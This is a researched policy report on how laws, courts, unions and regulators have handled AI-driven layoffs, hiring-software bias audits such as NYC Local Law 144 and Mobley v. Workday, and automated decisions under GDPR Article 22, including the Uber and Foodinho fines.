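New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a new question on the state's layoff form in January 2025. Employers must now state on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Those that tick the box then say on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. The state's labour department made the change without a new statute. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called it minimal but symbolically significant.

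The National Law Review reported that after a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation.

#### Why nobody ticked the box

Perhaps there were no such layoffs. The payroll data give this some support, since young workers in jobs exposed to AI were not leaving them more often. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite research that found tentative signs of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in exposed work. Employers also publicly attributed about 55,000 US job cuts to AI in 2025, just under 5% of all the cuts they announced, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

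As a rough estimate, if each of the 160 companies that filed had a 5% chance of having automation contribute to its layoffs, and all answered truthfully, the chance that none would tick the box is 0.95 multiplied by itself 160 times, or about 1 in 3,700. If each had a 1% chance, the figure is about 1 in 5. The result is therefore compatible with very few automation layoffs, but if they were even moderately common, some employers almost certainly left the box blank when they should have ticked it.

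They could have done so honestly, because the question is vague. The law firm Littler noted that Hochul's proposal gave no guidance on how employers should present the information. Suppose a bank introduces a chatbot, leaves vacancies in its call centre unfilled for a year, and then lays off 200 people when profits fall. The chatbot made the layoffs possible and the fall in profits prompted them, so a lawyer could defend either answer. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce. After Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, Jassy said that AI was not the reason, "not right now at least".

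An employer also loses nothing by leaving the automation box blank. New York can make a company that gives no notice pay up to 60 days' wages and a daily fine, but it has no separate penalty for a wrong answer about automation. To challenge an answer, officials would have to prove why managers made the cuts, probably from internal emails. By the expected-penalty test, even slight harm to its reputation is enough to deter an employer from ticking the box. The notices are public, and the first company to admit that it had replaced workers with AI could expect national news coverage.

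An employer that fears bad publicity can have reason to play down AI's role in job cuts when it reports to the labour department. The same employer can have reason to exaggerate that role to shareholders, because investors may prefer to hear that a company is cutting jobs because of good software rather than poor sales. Gizmodo reports that critics have accused companies of using AI as a scapegoat. Neither the reports to the department nor the statements to shareholders therefore give a reliable count of jobs lost to AI.

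The question is vague and there is no penalty, which would be enough to explain a count of zero even if a fair number of the layoffs involved automation. New York could check by picking a few notices at random and comparing the answers with the companies' budgets and internal plans. Without such a check, the blank boxes are very weak evidence about automation.

### Reporting bills in Congress

In November 2025 U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). It would make major companies and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Warner said that "good policy starts with good data" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

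The reports would be quarterly and cover hiring and retraining as well as layoffs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses* (2025). They would improve on New York's form if companies can say which vacancies they left unfilled because of AI, but they would still depend on employers' own account of their motives.

The bill went to a Senate committee. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 to measure or address AI's effects on work. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows a selection of federal AI bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted by August 3, 2026, and that act does not concern jobs.

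### Chinese rulings on dismissal

Most American workers are employed "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that no law forbids, including that software is cheaper. Chinese law requires employers to have a permitted reason. They can dismiss a worker if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides have tried and failed to agree on new terms. Employers who replaced people with AI have argued that the technology was such a change.

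In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published an arbitration case about a worker who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His company switched to automated collection, closed his department and dismissed him. The arbitration panel reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an event outside its control, and that the company should first have tried to renegotiate his contract, retrain him or offer him a suitable transfer. The panel awarded him about 790,000 yuan (roughly $110,000).

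A court in Hangzhou took the same view in a case it publicised in spring 2026. A technology company had automated much of a quality inspector's work and offered the inspector another post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. The inspector refused, and the company ended the contract. The court found the dismissal unlawful and did not accept a post with a 40% pay cut as a reasonable alternative. Cases that Chinese authorities publish as models guide other tribunals but, unlike precedents in American courts, do not bind them.

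These rulings put a legal limit on displacement, but violating it costs companies fairly little. Chinese law sets severance at one month's pay for each year of service, with caps for high earners, and doubles it if the dismissal was unlawful. An employee unaffected by the caps who has 15 years' service would get 15 months' pay after a lawful dismissal and 30 after an unlawful one. If the software that replaces the employee costs almost nothing to run, the company recovers the extra 15 months' pay from saved wages in about 15 months. A worker can ask for the job back instead of the money, but a tribunal may find that the job no longer exists.

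Nobody has published figures on how many Chinese employers changed their plans because of the rulings. The rulings also don't help graduates who were never hired.

### What union contracts changed

Some of the strongest limits on automation in the United States are in union contracts. A contract binds only the employers who sign it and expires after a few years, but a union can watch for breaches and take them to arbitration without waiting for a regulator.

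After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a three-year agreement that limited how Hollywood studios could use AI. Studios could not treat AI as a writer or count its output as the source material for a script. The rule on source material mattered for pay because writers earn less for adapting existing material than for original work. Studios also could not make writers use AI, and had to tell them if any material they gave them came from AI.

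The agreement protected writers' credit and fees on the work that existed, but did not require studios to make a set number of programmes. The guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. The fall shows that a limit on AI cannot guarantee work when employers are cutting back for other reasons. It isn't evidence that the AI terms failed, because the strike and studios' cuts to streaming spending explain much of it.

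Unlike the writers' agreement, the contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts directly limits how many jobs a machine can replace, at least until 2030. The International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024, and its members approved the six-year contract in February 2025. It keeps an existing ban on fully automated equipment but lets ports bring in semi-automated cranes, with staffing guarantees for union members.

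The dockworkers could insist on this because a strike closes ports that importers cannot easily avoid. Few workers in occupations exposed to automation have that much power. About 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and customer service staff and junior programmers rarely do.

### From reporting to control

Requiring companies to report a harm can sometimes reduce it without any further rule. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Other environmental laws and changes in how factories made their estimates explain part of that fall. The public could also compare factories, and companies disliked ranking among those with the largest releases. New York's question about automation can't create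 that pressure while every employer gives the same answer.

A few laws go beyond reporting and restrict the replacement of workers. New York's 2024 law on state agencies' use of automated systems protects state employees from losing their positions to those systems. California requires the instructor of a community college course to be a qualified person. Both laws apply to public employers, whose staffing legislators already control.

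Extending such a rule to private companies would mean deciding what counts as replacement. A ban on dismissing people whose tasks software has taken over would not cover a company that waits for people to leave, or one that loses business to an automated competitor. It could also discourage hiring. David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab estimated in 2006 that employment rates fell by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points in US states when their courts began to recognise some claims for wrongful dismissal in the 1970s and 1980s. Reduced hiring would probably fall heavily on young people looking for a first job, the group AI appears to be affecting most.

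Legislators could instead allow automation and compensate the workers it harms. For decades, the United States compensated workers displaced by imports through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones. He found that workers who received the help earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. The programme stopped taking new applicants in July 2022, when Congress let it lapse.

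A version for AI would face the same difficulty as New York's form, because officials would have no records showing that software replaced a worker. With imports, they could check a claim against trade statistics and ask a company's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. A programme open to anyone who had lost work, whatever the cause, would avoid having to establish the employer's reason but would cost more. To reach people who were never hired, it would also have to accept applicants with no previous employer, perhaps by subsidising first jobs in occupations where hiring has fallen.

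## Hiring software: New York City's audit law and discrimination suits

New York City was the first government to make employers test commercial hiring software for bias. Its Local Law 144 has applied since July 5, 2023, so unlike Colorado's AI Act, it has been in force long enough to study. Few employers have published their test results, and the city has seldom checked whether employers comply. Older discrimination law has led to at least one small settlement and a very large lawsuit that has not reached trial.

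### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, and must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion.

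Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties. The law covers a company that ranks applicants by the software's score, but not one whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview.

An employer that is covered must do three things:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must test the tool at least once a year, comparing results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.
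- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, with the date it began using the tool.
- **Notice.** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants about it and list the qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer need not offer one, so for many the only way to avoid the software is not to apply.

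Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year would cost at most about $547,000. The law gives rejected applicants no new right to sue, so enforcement depends on the department.

### How an impact ratio works

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advanced, and then divides it by the rate of the most successful group. In this invented example, 900 people apply to a bank and its software picks 405 for interview:

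| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 150 | 72 | 48% | 0.96 |
| Hispanic | 150 | 63 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

For Black applicants the ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination. A low ratio doesn't prove that the employer broke the law, because it may be due to chance in a small group, or the employer may be able to show that the software measures something the job requires.

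The bank would meet Local Law 144's publication requirement by posting these figures. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to fix or stop using a tool that scores badly.

When a tool only scores applicants and the employer chooses the cut-off, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rate is 5% for women and 15% for men, a ratio of 0.33.

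### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) was the first study of whether employers obeyed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

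Nobody outside the 267 companies knows how many of them had to publish an audit, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have decided that its recruiters' judgment outweighs the score, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer obeyed or broke the law. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

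Some of those employers were probably exempt. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says a company can properly consider itself exempt if its managers play the predominant role in decisions. The students may also have missed some documents because they did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit with low ratios, because it could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. No federal rule protects an employer that publishes one in good faith. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York published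 ratios below 0.80 and later removed the report. It did not answer the researchers' questions, so its reason is unknown.

### What the published audits show

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of audits for *Auditing the Audits*. They searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, and the others work at universities.

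In this collection, 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. That is a share of audits, whereas nine in 386 is a share of individual ratios, so the two results may be compatible. The reports that Wright and colleagues analysed held about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of all ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one. A single low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence of bias. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

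Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and a few audits lacked it for most applicants. In the bank example, suppose another 100 people applied without stating their race. If all were Hispanic and the software rejected them all, the Hispanic selection rate would be 63 ÷ 250, or 25%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.50. If the software instead selected all 100, the ratio would rise to 1.30.

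Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the most extreme case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the rest. The 28% figure is more realistic, but it still leaves many apparently good results in doubt.

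The law also lets employers rely on data from other companies that use the same tool, though those companies may set different cut-offs or hire for different jobs. Auditors can use test data if there is too little real data. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a similar result, however biased the software is.

Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the audited tool, and others may have let the audit lapse. The researchers recommend making employers file every audit with the regulator in a standard format and keep old versions online. These changes would make the published results easier to study, but they would not reveal employers who wrongly consider themselves exempt.

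### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. The difference suggests that the department was missing problems in documents anyone could read online. But nobody had tested the potential violations in a hearing, and one company could account for several, so the audit does not show that 17 companies broke the law.

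The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software reached the right place. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because applicants are often unaware of the software, as DiNapoli's office noted in a newsletter reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025).

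The expected penalty for staying silent was therefore close to zero, while publishing a bad result could invite a lawsuit.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. Interviews matter most for null compliance, because whether the law applies depends on how recruiters use a score, and investigators cannot learn that from a website.

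The department has since got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the FTC under Lina Khan. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warned companies in November that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. At a city council hearing in October, whistleblowers from AI companies and worker advocates testified alongside officials. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

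It is unclear whether any of this has led to a fine under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, though a study of employees may not cover the people the software rejected.

### The iTutorGroup settlement

Federal law has banned employment discrimination by race and sex since 1964, by age against people aged 40 or over since 1967, and by disability since 1990. Lawyers distinguish **disparate treatment**, which is deliberately treating people differently because of a protected trait, from **disparate impact**, which is using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without adequate justification. Most worries about hiring software concern disparate impact, since a program can learn to favour one group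 without anyone intending it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, sued iTutorGroup in 2022. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant noticed after applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later one. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, at most about $1,800 each, and to adopt new policies and training. It denied wrongdoing.

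An age limit written into a program is not much like a system that learns from data, though people often call this the first settlement over AI hiring bias. That difference may explain why Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency has never brought its own case against an employer's use of AI. The settlement is evidence that old law can be applied to crude automated discrimination when an applicant finds a way to expose it. Changing the birth date on an application would be much less useful for exposing software that infers age from the length of someone's career.

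### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of that harder problem is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

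Workday was not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law applied to it at all. The legal blog Law and the Workplace (2025) describes Mobley's argument that employers had made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be liable on this theory if Mobley proved it. Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, most of whom rent their software and cannot inspect how it works, but a judgment against a supplier could change the software for thousands of employers at once.

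In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join his age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied that "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." The law firm DWT (2025) cautioned that the standard at this stage is low and that courts examine the evidence much more closely later.

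Two rulings in 2026 widened the case:

- **Age.** In March Lin held that job applicants, and not just existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) noted, so a higher court may yet overrule her.
- **Disability and state law.** In June she allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in a career. She also ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).

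The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age group, which would leave its members to sue individually. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the data contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

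Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people joined the lawsuit after employers turned them down, so their accounts will be full of rejections whether or not the employer had enabled a disputed feature. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all older and younger applicants, with and without the software.

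The missing age data is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. Local Law 144 would not have helped them, because its audits cover only race and sex. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and says that its tools assess only qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

Few others have sued, although more than 80% of US employers said they use AI in hiring, according to surveys cited by Claims Journal. Experts told thesame publication that applicants often don't know about the software and that suing over new technology is difficult. In another closely watched California case, applicants accuse Eightfold AI of secretly compiling reports that ranked their likelihood of success. That claim concerns secrecy and consent, so the plaintiffs may not need to prove that the rankings were biased.

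The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn much of its help for applicants who sue. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, citing its guidance on AI and hiring, but later deleted that guidance. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Applicants can still sue, but they now have to find the money and evidence without much federal support.

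### Newer rules in Illinois, California and Connecticut

Several states have since amended their discrimination laws to address AI explicitly. These laws prohibit the biased result itself, which avoids one weakness of New York City's approach.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal, even if the effect is unintended. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Illinois does not require a bias audit. Someone who suspects discrimination can complain to the state's human rights department and may later sue.

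In California, regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025, confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems. Employers must keep records from these systems for four years, which should help applicants whose cases take as long as Mobley's. Courts can also consider whether an employer tested its software for bias and what it did about the results. Testing and fixing a tool may strengthen an employer's defence in California, while in New York City a published audit may mainly help the applicants suing the employer.

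Starting January 1, 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to notify applicants about automated hiring decisions and, in some cases, to let them opt out. The rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so employers may be able to avoid them by giving recruiters a larger role, much as they can in New York City.

Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The applicant still has to show that discrimination took place.

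### Whether hiring has changed

No study has yet shown that any of these laws changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether Local Law 144 was reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. The audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected don't show the law's effect either, because only 13 reports had versions for both years, and some of the later versions appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones.

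Some evidence suggests that the law led employers to avoid hiring software. One company told Wright and colleagues that, because of the law, it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers avoiding the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fair the recruiters who replaced the software were, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

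Researchers can measure hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race, sex or age, and counting the replies. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applications with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a reply than those with distinctively white names. Repeating such an experiment in New York City and in similar cities without an audit law would show whether the gaps differ now. To attribute a difference to Local Law 144, researchers would also need comparable results from before July 2023, and a nationwide experiment may include too few New York jobs to provide them.

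## Automated decisions by governments, lenders and gig platforms

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has restricted automated decisions by governments, banks, delivery apps and employers since May 2018. Courts and regulators have used it against several companies, and some of the conduct they challenged has stopped, but the largest penalty came four years after the period it covered. Two government schemes, in Australia and the Netherlands, harmed hundreds of thousands of people even though the law already prohibited much of what officials were doing.

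### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions include refusing a loan or cutting off a driver's income, but not recommending a film.

An organisation may still automate a significant decision in three situations:

- the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person
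- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights
- the person has given explicit consent

Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent to make an automated decision about someone must let that person contest the decision, give their side and have a human intervene. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

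The word "solely" gives organisations a way to avoid these rules. Suppose a lender's software rejects 300 applications a day and a single employee confirms every rejection. In a 7.5-hour working day, the employee has 90 seconds for each application. If the employee sees only a score and has never overruled it, the software is making the decisions, but the lender can still say that a human approved them.

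Regulators do not accept human review that is only a formality. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). But rejected applicants cannot see how long the reviewer spent on their case or how often reviewers disagree with the score. Many people are also unaware that they can ask for a human to step in, including almost 40% of those in the Netherlands, according to a survey by the same authority.

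### The credit score rulings

The first major ruling on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because lenders decide whom to refuse.

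That argument would have left applicants without an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, supposedly made no decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap by treating the score as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

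The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, noted that the court relied on a finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that often approves people with poor scores could argue that it doesn't draw strongly on them. Regulators can check this, unlike the motives behind a layoff, by comparing the scores with the lender's decisions.

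The second ruling, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), set out what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not disclose its algorithm, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a page of equations would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

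Authorities have since applied Article 22 more often. PPC Land lists an Austrian decision against automated credit scoring in September 2025, a German court order two months later requiring SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and a Berlin ruling in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. SCHUFA also announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria that people can check themselves. The rulings probably encouraged that change, but nobody has measured whether lenders now wrongly refuse fewer people.

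### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a data law package, separate from the omnibus that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The change would replace the article's prohibition and its exceptions with a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition.

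National governments resisted part of the change. The April draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper for their negotiators, kept the prohibition. But the draft's preamble also kept the Commission's looser reading of when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, which leaves a lot of room for automation and could matter more in practice. A strict reading would leave little, because almost any bank or platform could employ people to make its decisions.

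The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own. Talks on a final text cannot start until Parliament does, so Article 22 remains in its original form.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

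Gig platforms use software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend workers. Drivers, mostly from Britain, took Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Some had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud, which they denied.

In March 2021 the district court ruled mostly for Uber. It accepted Uber's account that employees in Kraków had reviewed the fraud cases, and therefore found that the decisions were not solely automated. It ruled against Ola over a system that automatically deducted money from drivers' earnings, and ordered the company to explain it.

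The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the Kraków reviewers' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications, and the drivers had no chance to put their case. The court also ordered Uber to explain how its software set pay and allocated rides. Uber disclosed too little, and that October the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

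The drivers won information and a precedent about token human review, but the rulings did not require Uber to pay them more or use a different system. Ola left the British market in 2024, so an explanation of its decisions was of little use to its drivers there.

The information did let researchers measure changes in pay. In a 2025 study, Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had obtained their records through data protection law. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its median share of fares rose from 25% to 29% and drivers' hourly earnings fell. The drivers volunteered, so they may not be typical, and Uber disputed the findings. According to Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a study for the European Trade Union Institute argues that the Commission's package would weaken workers' data rights.

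### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so there was no need to argue about whether a reviewer's role was symbolic.

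The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. It covered conduct from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine probably did not cause that change, because it came so late. The investigation and the Amsterdam lawsuits may have contributed, but nobody has published evidence that separates their effect from that of Uber's other reasons for changing its system.

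The fine equals about €4.8 million for each of the 171 drivers, but all of it goes to the Dutch state. A driver who lost earnings would have to sue for compensation. Uber has appealed. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines from the same complaint, of €10 million and €290 million. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. A large company can therefore expect to pay a fine years later, and perhaps to pay less, which weakens deterrence even when the announced fine is high.

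### Italy fines Foodinho twice

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million over software that managed about 19,000 riders. The software gave each rider an "excellence score", and riders with high scores could book shifts first. Foodinho had not properly explained the system, checked it for accuracy and bias, or given riders a way to have a human review its decisions. The authority ordered the company to fix these failures.

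A Milan court annulled the fine as disproportionate, and Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in 2023. By then the authority was investigating Foodinho again. Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, had died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Afterwards the company's system sent his account a standard message saying it had deactivated him for breaking his contract.

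The second investigation ended in November 2024 with a larger fine of €5 million, or less than €143 for each of the more than 35,000 riders then in the company's records. The authority again found automated decisions without adequate safeguards, so the first fine and order had not brought the company into compliance. It also found that the app had sent riders' locations to other companies, sometimes when the riders were not working. It banned further use of facial recognition to check riders' identities.

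Courts have also applied other branches of law to these platforms. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's software unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts because of illness or a strike, and in 2026 a Milan court put Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian businesses under a judge's supervision because of labour exploitation (Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Deliveroo had stopped using the software before the Bologna ruling.

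### The platform work directive

The EU adopted a directive on platform work in 2024, partly to end the need for such lawsuits. It goes further than Article 22. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker or close their account, even if the worker agreed in a contract to automated decisions. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

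EU governments must write a directive into national law before workers can generally use it against a private company. The deadline was December 2, 2026. Only four of the 27 member states met it: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few, including Sweden and Bulgaria, already had some of the rules. The European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms.

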